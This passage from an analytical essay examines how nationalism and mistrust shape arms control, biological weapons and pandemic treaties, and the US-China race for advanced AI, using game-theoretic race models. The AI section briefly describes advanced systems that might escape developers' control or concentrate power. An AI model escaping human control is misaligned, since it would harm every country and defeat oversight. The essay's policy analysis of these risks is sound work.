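The meeting is evidence that nationalist leaders can cooperate, since all three put national greatness at the centre of their politics and still agreed on a common text. They agreed most clearly on their dislike of outside constraint. The court they criticised has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, and the Trump administration has imposed sanctions on its officials. Nationalists in different countries can easily unite against an international court because each of them keeps more freedom of action by doing so, whereas limits on nuclear weapons would require each of them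 to give some up.

For that reason the declaration reveals little about trust. A government planning to expand its arsenal or attack a neighbour could have signed it as readily as a peaceful one, so it is not a costly signal of the kind Kydd thinks can change a rival's mind. *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* (City News Service, 2026) reports that Xi warned at the meeting that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict, and asked for ways to manage crises. Yet his government has resisted a new agreement to give notice of missile launches, which is one of the simplest such measures.

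In one hint of movement from China, Xi did not repeat its usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American ones, so China may still hold to the condition in private. Trump's reputation as a hawk might help him sell a deal at home, but he said large American cuts would be hard for him to make.

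The summit may also have weakened trust among allies. The Korea Times reports that the trip made American allies more uneasy about Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin. The Polish or South Korean government may see an American president calling Putin his friend as another reason to have nuclear weapons, even if the friendship makes war between the superpowers less likely.

The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with notice of missile launches. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia, but the United States and China do not. China voluntarily notified the United States before test-firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A promise to do so every time would reveal almost nothing about China's forces and would not limit them. But it would make American officers less likely to misread a launch, and China would have to keep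 the promise even when relations were bad.

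## Nationalism, mistrust and biological threats

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a fermentation tank is growing a vaccine or a weapon. Bans on biological weapons therefore depend more on trust between governments than limits on missiles do. In pandemics, governments worry more that cooperation will go unrewarded, since almost every country loses from an outbreak and few fear that a rival will start one on purpose. A country that reports a new disease may lose trade and tourists, and one that shares virus samples may get none of the resulting vaccine.

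### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans making and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons but allows them for protective and other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs. A government that suspects cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

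The treaty has no inspectors because the Soviet Union resisted them and the United States did not think it needed them. Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, after advisers told him that germ weapons were unreliable in battle and that poorer countries might copy them. American officials also expected nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack whether or not anyone cheated. In the simple arms game, they thought lacking germ weapons when a rival had them was only slightly worse than having them, so they needed little trust to sign.

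The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

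Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret biological weapons programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet team and found no sign of one. If Soviet leaders shared his earlier belief, mistrust helped cause the largest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. But Biopreparat's budget depended on that belief, so the organisation also had an interest in holding it.

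### When defence looks like attack

Research on defending against germ weapons often requires making small amounts of them. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. The government called all three projects defensive, and they probably were, since officials wanted to know what terrorists or other states could do. But it had omitted them from the yearly declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange to reassure each other, and American officials would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Russia.

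Defensive and offensive biological work look alike. Jervis considered this most dangerous when attack is also easier than defence. Secrecy makes defensive work look more suspicious. Publishing the details could reduce suspicion, but it could also show an attacker which defences don't work.

Russia exploited this ambiguity after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It accused the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American money through the programme Nunn and Lugar started. In November it asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Russia offered no convincing evidence, but there was no standing inspectorate that could visit the laboratories, so most governments had to judge the accusation largely by which side they trusted.

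### Two attempts at verification

From 1995 to 2001 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits and submit to investigations if another member accused them of breaking the treaty. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American defence researchers and drug companies. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

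These objections closely match Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control fails, since the inspections would have revealed too much and detected too little. Dislike of outside constraint may also have contributed, because the same administration announced that December that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But Bill Clinton's administration, which was friendlier to treaties, had also resisted routine visits.

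BWC members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group with seven topics, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). By the end of the group's ninth session on 21 August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). During the session, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a proposal on confidence-building measures, and delegates settled that part of the text the same afternoon.

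Almost all the text on verification is now settled too, but it only describes what future talks on verification might cover. If delegates agree on the report, it would set up two bodies, one to advise on science and one to organise international assistance, but it would not introduce inspections. Delegates still disagree about sanctions and about limits on transfers of biological technology.

The group has one week of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. It bans the use of biological weapons,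 so it would suit investigations of attacks better than checks on laboratories.

### Mistrust or the difficulty of checking

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that the difficulty of checking laboratories is a larger obstacle to biological inspections than mistrust between states. Many of the governments that could not agree on biological inspections signed the convention in 1993, and it provides for routine visits to chemical plants and short-notice inspections on request. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent requires tonnes of distinctive ingredients, whereas a biological weapons programme can start from a vial, destroy its stock before a visit and grow it again within weeks.

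Inspectors would also raise many false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories that could make biological weapons and one of them does. If inspectors visit them all, with an 80% chance of suspecting the laboratory that makes weapons and a 5% chance of suspecting each of the others, they will probably suspect the right one, along with about 50 that make no weapons. The chance that a suspected laboratory makes weapons is less than 2%.

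Mistrust affects how governments interpret such results. A rival may treat every suspicious laboratory as proof of cheating, even if a friendly government might accept an innocent explanation for most of them. According to Alibek, the Soviet team that toured American sites in 1991 reported that the United States had an offensive programme, although he had seen nothing to support this.

Inspections might still catch a programme as large as the Soviet one, because factories are harder to hide than vials. In 1995 UN inspectors showed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use, and Iraq admitted making biological weapons. But the inspectors had powers that Iraq accepted only after losing a war. If states trusted each other more, they would be more willing to accept inspections and believe the results, but no plausible increase in trust would let inspectors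 find a small, careful programme.

### From the first case to the vaccine

South Africa alerted the world to the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. Putting one's own country first in this way can do harm at the start of an outbreak, because a health minister who expects such restrictions has a reason to wait for more test results before reporting a new disease.

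The US and Chinese governments still disagree about how openly China shared information early in the COVID-19 outbreak. The US health department accuses China of underreporting cases, suppressing information and delaying confirmation that the virus spread between people, according to Fox News' *US formally exits World Health Organization* (2026). The Chinese government says it kept the World Health Organization (WHO) informed from early January 2020 and shared the virus's genome promptly.

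The record supports much of the criticism. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before a team in Shanghai published the genome on 11 January without official permission. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. But an independent panel set up at the request of WHO's members also concluded, in 2021, that WHO could have declared an emergency about a week sooner and that many governments then wasted February.

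China's delay in disclosing the COVID-19 outbreak may have had less to do with nationalism than with autocracy, in which local officials often hide bad news from their superiors. The people of Wuhan were themselves among the first people officials kept uninformed. Nationalism probably did more damage later, when a Chinese spokesman suggested that American soldiers had brought the virus to Wuhan and Donald Trump called it the "Chinese virus". After that, any Chinese cooperation with an inquiry into the virus's origin could look like an admission that China was to blame.

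Countries can also withhold samples. Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu viruses to WHO laboratories around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over the viruses. She later suggested that the United States might turn such samples into weapons. Fear of biological weapons can thus weaken defences against natural disease. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which companies that use flu samples promise some of their products or money in return.

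Once a pandemic has spread, governments often keep medical supplies at home. Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment in March 2020, when Italy badly needed them. India halted most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, during its own worst wave, which cut off the main supplier of COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. Most governments would find it hard to export vaccines while their own citizens were dying. But export bans encourage retaliation, which could stop production because vaccines can depend on supplies from many countries. Pfizer's vaccine, for example, needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries.

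### What unequal vaccine sharing cost

Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, simulated the pandemic in 152 countries to estimate the harm this did. In the scenario with the most sharing, governments pooled all doses from the start of 2021 and divided them among countries in proportion to the number of people each still had to vaccinate. Total supply stayed the same, every country vaccinated its oldest people first, and 90% of people over 60 and 80% of younger people accepted the vaccine.

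Full vaccine sharing would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 13.3% of the total, even if nobody changed their behaviour. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and risen by 22% in high-income ones. The rise in high-income countries would have been 16% if the scheme had also allowed for their older populations.

In the model, the benefit is much larger if rich countries keep their restrictions for longer to make up for the doses they give away. Deaths then fall from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, saving roughly 3.6 million lives. This estimate is less reliable, partly because Moore and colleagues assume that more infectious variants appear as worldwide infections grow. With fewer infections, the Delta variant never arises in their simulation. But Delta had already appeared in India by late 2020, before any sharing could have begun, so sharing could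 at most have slowed its spread.

Even the lower estimate may be too high, because some poor countries lacked the staff and refrigeration to deliver more doses quickly, and many people refused them. That estimate is still large compared with the 14.4 million deaths that vaccines prevented in their first year, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

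Governments had options between keeping all their vaccine doses and sharing them equally among countries. In the model, countries that gave doses away once they had vaccinated everyone over 65 could still have prevented many deaths abroad. Waiting until they had also vaccinated everyone over 40 lost most of the benefit, because by then the virus had already infected much of the population in poorer countries.

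Other models suggest that the shortage of vaccines mattered at least as much as how they were distributed. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) found that 20 poorer countries would have avoided between 54% and 94% of their COVID-19 deaths up to October 2021 if they had vaccinated people as fast as the United States did. If they had started when the United States did but received no more doses, they would have avoided between 6% and 50%. *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity* (Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole, 2023) found that equal distribution alone would not have stopped the pandemic. Stopping it would have required vaccinating 60% more people under the actual distribution, or 32% more under an equal one.

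It is unclear whether national priority reduced or increased the supply of vaccine. Moore and colleagues suggest that countries with plenty of vaccine had little incentive to produce more for others. But those countries' governments had paid companies billions of dollars in advance because they expected to receive the first doses, and they might have paid less under a sharing scheme. The model cannot show which effect was larger because it holds supply fixed.

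Leaders who were not nationalists also hoarded vaccines. Canada under Justin Trudeau, for example, ordered enough doses to vaccinate its population several times over. Voters everywhere expect their government to protect them first, so replacing nationalist leaders would probably not have changed vaccine distribution much.

### The American departure from the World Health Organization

Nationalism is easier to see in the US departure from WHO. Trump gave notice on his first day back in office, and the departure took effect on 22 January 2026, two weeks after he ordered the other withdrawals. According to Outlook India's *US Completes Withdrawal From World Health Organization* (2026), the administration cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, political influence by some of its members and an unfair share of the costs. This was Trump's second attempt to leave, as Joe Biden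 had reversed the first in 2021.

The complaint about WHO's response to COVID-19 has some substance, since the organisation praised China in public while some of its officials complained in private that Chinese authorities were withholding data. But WHO cannot force governments to disclose information, and it may have praised China to keep receiving it. The US administration's complaints were about status and sovereignty as much as health. It resented that no American had ever led the organisation, and its officials announced that the country had freed itself from WHO's constraints, according to TRT World's *US exits WHO after nearly eight decades* (2026).

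If China already has too much influence in WHO, an American departure will probably give it more. The United States supplied about a fifth of the budget and left owing more than $270 million, which it denies having to pay, according to The Indian Express' *US officially exits World Health Organization* (2026). The administration plans to rely on agreements with individual countries and on more than 2,000 health department staff working in 63 countries. That may work well in friendly countries with strong laboratories, but the next pandemic could start in a country that would report an outbreak to an international body and not to the United States.

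### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, four months after the United States withdrew from the negotiations. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination, although many nationalist critics had feared it would. It aims to give WHO access to 20% of participating companies' output of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated.

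Countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. They missed a deadline in May 2026 and met again from 2 to 13 November without finishing. They hope to complete the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

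The main dispute is over promises of vaccines in return for sharing viruses. A country hands over a virus at the start of an outbreak but receives vaccines only months later, when the countries that make them will want to keep them. Developing countries therefore want companies to sign binding contracts before using samples or genetic sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want scientists to have anonymous access to the sequences, which would make it hard to tell who owes what.

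Algeria, speaking for the African countries in November, argued that a system without guaranteed benefits "will not earn the trust of those who provide the materials". *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the African proposal, in which countries or regions would keep control of the pathogens and data, and manufacturers would have to accept their terms and sign a contract with WHO before getting access. Pakistan argued that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return. Both proposals would make benefits depend on records and contracts rather than goodwill, much as weapons agreements rely on inspections.

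The case for open access is stronger than developing countries tend to admit. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of China sharing the genome, and a contract that delayed such work by a few weeks could lead to many deaths. But poorer countries' experience in 2021 gave them good reason to doubt that they will get vaccines unless a contract guarantees it, and their mistrust comes more from that experience than from nationalism.

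The slow pace of the talks does not seem to be a sign of hostility. Delegates described the September session as calm, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. The delegates were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part.

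### When national feeling helps

National feeling may also help countries fight disease, as it may have done in the campaign against smallpox. Van Bavel, Cichocka and colleagues (2022), in *National identity predicts public health support during a global pandemic*, surveyed 49,968 people in 67 countries in April and May 2020. They measured national identification by asking people, for example, whether their nationality was an important part of who they were. They separately measured national narcissism, the belief that one's nation is exceptional but unappreciated, by asking, for example, whether their nation deserved special treatment.

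People who identified more strongly with their country reported keeping more distance from others, washing their hands more and supporting stricter policies. The differences were small, with each extra point of identification on a scale from 0 to 10 associated with about 0.13 points more on each measure of public health support. National narcissism was almost unrelated to keeping distance, and weakly and positively related to hygiene and support for policies.

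Van Bavel and colleagues then compared 42 countries using phone location data, which do not rely on self-reports. Movement fell more in countries where people had expressed greater national pride and closeness to their nation before the pandemic, with a correlation of −0.40. This does not show cause and effect, because a third factor could explain both the stronger national feeling and the larger drop in movement.

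Dang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between national identity and public health support*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker links. They used a statistical model to group people by their answers to the health questions, then checked whether those answers were linked to national identification within each group. They found a link in only five of the eight groups they could analyse. But the links are weaker partly because of the method, since anything that predicts an answer will look weaker among people who gave similar answers.

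Their criticism of the comparison between countries is more persuasive. Once Dang and colleagues controlled for health, education and income, the correlation weakened to −0.29 and was no longer statistically significant. With only 42 countries in the sample, that result is compatible with either a moderate effect or none.

National identification resembles patriotism, while national narcissism is closer to nationalism as defined here. The surveys therefore modestly support the idea that patriotism helps public health, but provide little evidence that nationalism makes people less willing to follow health rules. They do not show how either affects people's willingness to share vaccines with foreigners.

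### Mirror life

In December 2024, scientists from nine countries called on others not to create mirror life, such as bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, such bacteria could spread through every ecosystem and eventually kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells but stopped.

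States should need less trust to agree not to create mirror life than to limit almost any other weapon or technology. A mirror bacterium that spread everywhere would threaten the country that made it, so a government would gain little by cheating. Mirror bacteria aren't sold commercially, and armies don't depend on them. Yet as of January 2026, governments still had no international plan to prevent their creation.

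Mistrust between governments doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to a ban on mirror cells, because they have barely begun to negotiate one. A bigger problem is that the early research has legitimate uses. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines because they break down slowly in the body. Scientists also disagree about which steps towards a whole cell are safe. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would not clearly forbid a civilian laboratory from making a mirror bacterium for a peaceful purpose. Governments could close that gap by agreeing to ban the creation of mirror cells for any purpose while allowing work on individual molecules.

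## Nationalism, mistrust and the race for advanced AI

Many officials believe that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI would gain a great deal, perhaps enough to dominate all the others, whereas a government would gain little by being the first to make a mirror bacterium. By advanced AI they usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most capable people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. If nationalism and mistrust make developers hurry, the developers may skip tests that would reveal a dangerous system, and a system that escaped human control could harm every country.

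### How enmity makes competitors careless

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the trade-off between speed and safety. Each competitor has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A competitor values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when a competitor does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

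Suppose two competitors know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, its rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while losing would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

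If the United States leads China by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the American safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. China could still win by cutting its own safety level to 0.6, but it would gain nothing, because an American win already has an expected value to China of 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two competitors when *μ* is 1, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

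| What each competitor knows | Probability of disaster | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *μ*/(2*e*), or 0 if *μ* ≥ 2*e* | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 1 − 2*μ*/(3(1 + *e*)), or (1 + *e*)²/(3*μ*²) if *μ* ≥ 1 + *e* | 67% | 47% |
| Both capabilities | *e*(3*μ* − *e*)/(3*μ*²), or 1 − *μ*/(3*e*) if *μ* < *e* | 67% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger whatever the competitors know. It helps least when each knows only its own capability, because a competitor that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway and so risks little by cutting corners. More competitors usually increase the danger. With enmity at 1 and nobody knowing anyone's capability, going from two competitors to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The danger falls when skill matters more than haste (a higher *μ* in the model).

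These percentages depend on the assumptions that the competitors run one race, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a small lead always decides the result, so they are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out competitors who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, although an extreme nationalist might.

Nationalism is only one source of enmity in this sense. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that losing can be costly either because the winner is a bitter rival or because the technology is very powerful. They think the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. But even friendly governments might fear losing if the winner could dominate everyone else.

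Enmity also differs from mistrust. In the model, competitors know exactly what their rivals want, so two governments that understood each other could still race to disaster. Better communication would help only if it made them mind losing less.

### When knowing about a rival helps

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be harmful, because two competitors who learn that they are close have every reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on the assumption that the better performer always wins. They let luck play a part by making the probability that competitor *i* beats competitor *j*

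e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)),

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), *k* is performance (capability minus safety) and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a competitor wins about 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10.

When each side can see the other's capability, it may learn that the gap is large and relax, or that the gap is small and hurry. Openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is low, because hurrying gains little, but more dangerous when *m* is high, because a slight cut in safety can win the race. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous option when *m* reaches about 6. The competitors are never worse off if neither knows even its own capability, but real governments know at least something about their own laboratories.

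Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, feared it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet satellite Sputnik was a real achievement that everyone could see, and it made the United States, a close competitor, speed up. These examples fit the model only loosely, because the main danger from the missiles was that someone would use them, not that a hurried engineer would cause an accident.

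AI may be moving towards the more dangerous case. Developers publish test results that let rivals see how close they are, and a small advantage in computing power could be decisive if more of it reliably produces a better system. If progress depends instead on new ideas that nobody can predict, luck matters more and openness should be safer. In either case, competitors take less care when the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because each receives less of the benefit of its own caution.

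### Trust and the decision to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and examines what would let two such firms stop.

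In their model, each advance by the leading firm brings a risk of disaster, and a firm that stops still earns profits from what it has already built. A firm that expects its rival to stay where it is will continue as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the chance of disaster. For example, if another month of work would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk, the firm continues. Once the risk is as large as the gain, each firm would stop if the other did. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by that point.

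If detection is slow, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops could fall behind for months before its rival notices. Mistrust has a similar effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that the other is a "crazy" type that will never stop. When that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop early or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost always stop.

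When firms moderately mistrust each other, faster detection can at first increase the danger, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is very fast. Better verification therefore cannot always make up for low trust, especially if the improvement is small.

Fudenberg and Koh write that the model may also apply to states. A nationalist leader who swears never to slow down looks like the type that never stops, even if he would accept a mutual pause in private. But the model assumes that a firm that has stopped can never start again, whereas a government could, so its rivals would have to keep checking that it hadn't.

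### What experiments and games found

People in a laboratory race reacted more to their opponent than to the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 participants for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could develop AI safely and move one step, or develop it unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more money. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

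The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. In their fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful and those who were behind less careful, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

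This supports the idea that one side's recklessness spreads to the other. But the finding is exploratory and needs a new experiment to confirm it. Also, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas in an AI race one country's carelessness could harm everyone.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. It reports that AI races destabilised the simulated world and that avoiding catastrophe usually required international cooperation. Players often reached agreements, but these were fragile. The evidence consists of the organisers' observations of their own game, whose rules partly determine what can happen, so it shows how a race could develop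 but doesn't establish how likely one is.

### Whether states are racing

Competition over AI is real, but a race between states to superintelligence would be something more specific. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as an AI policy driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. A racing government would avoid rules that slowed its own developers and try to slow its competitors.

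American policy fits much of this description. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

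Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race to superintelligence between the United States and China is largely a narrative. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be harmful even if no race exists, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation look naive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A 2025 Chinese government plan concentrates on spreading AI through industry and public services.

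AI spending is hard to interpret as a sign of nationalism because companies do most of it. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The largest American technology firms together spend several times that amount every year. Both sums show that companies expect AI to be profitable. They would expect this even if neither government were nationalistic, and Google would still compete with OpenAI if China had no AI industry.

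The chip trade also fits poorly with an all-out race. The US lets China buy the H200, a powerful but second-tier Nvidia chip, under licence. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would probably buy every chip it could. But China may fear that the US will cut off the supply, and it could be building its own industry to prepare for a long race.

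So far, the evidence that the American government thinks it is in a race is much stronger than the evidence that the Chinese government is running one. The belief can still affect events, because American officials who expect China to race have a reason to race themselves, and Chinese officials may take American statements as proof that they must respond. Companies also benefit from the idea of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against rules on copyrighted material by warning that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

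### The case for a national lead

People can accept that AI is dangerous and still want their country to stay ahead. Their best argument is that somebody will build AGI anyway, so the careful country should build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made this case in 2024, thinks a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. A country could stop to fix a problem without losing its lead if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only weeks ahead.

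The simplest race model supports him. With enmity at 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one ahead by 0.6 chooses 0.6. Safety research may also need more advanced systems, since tests on weak ones may not reveal how strong ones behave. If so, a country that slowed down might learn less about how to control strong ones.

A lead would also keep the technology from a worse government. If AGI allowed its owner to overpower every other state, an authoritarian government could use it to make its rule permanent at home and extend that rule abroad. People can fear this without believing their own nation is superior. A Dutch or Canadian democrat who expects to live under whichever great power wins could prefer an American victory to a Chinese one.

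Finally, a strong lead might help in negotiations. Aschenbrenner suggests that once China saw that it could not win, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology competition, gives this some support. In the model, a country that is behind can agree not to develop a dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it. But when the rewards of being first are high, such a deal works only if the lead is neither too large nor too small.

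### Why racing may defeat itself

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety. A government that believes its rival is always about to catch up may use that time to extend its lead instead. It can also misjudge the size of its lead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of their abilities are often unreliable. They add that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

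A larger lead could also make the other side more reckless. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a country that is behind avoids risky technology if it is not very capable or the rivalry is moderate. When the rivals are very hostile, a capable country that is behind is more willing to cut corners, and the shared danger can fall if it catches up. If this is right, the case for a lead is weakest when nationalism is strong, because the country that is behind would then take the greatest risks to avoid defeat.

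In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) are also reasons not to race. If AGI would let its owner dominate the world, a rival that saw the United States close to building it would have a reason to attack first. They add that a system that powerful could also escape its developers' control, or give the few people who controlled it enough power to destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

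They conclude that governments face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing with numbers in which each country gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other does, so racing always looks better. They intend these numbers only as a ranking, but if we treat them as real values for illustration and assume that any race brings a chance *r* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *r*). That is less than the 3 each country gets if neither races when *r* is more than 25%.

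As in the simple arms game, a government must be sure enough that its rival will hold back, but how sure now depends on the chance of catastrophe, *r*. The government must be at least two-thirds sure if *r* is 40%, but only half sure if *r* is 50%. Governments that agreed AI was more dangerous could therefore stop with less trust in each other.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a more detailed model, in which a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and states differ in capability. If a catastrophe would be far worse than defeat, both states pause without being asked. If it would be somewhat less bad, they pause only if they trust each other. In a third case, the leader would pause but the country behind it would still race. In a fourth, both race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. This last case is most likely when the two are nearly equal in capability.

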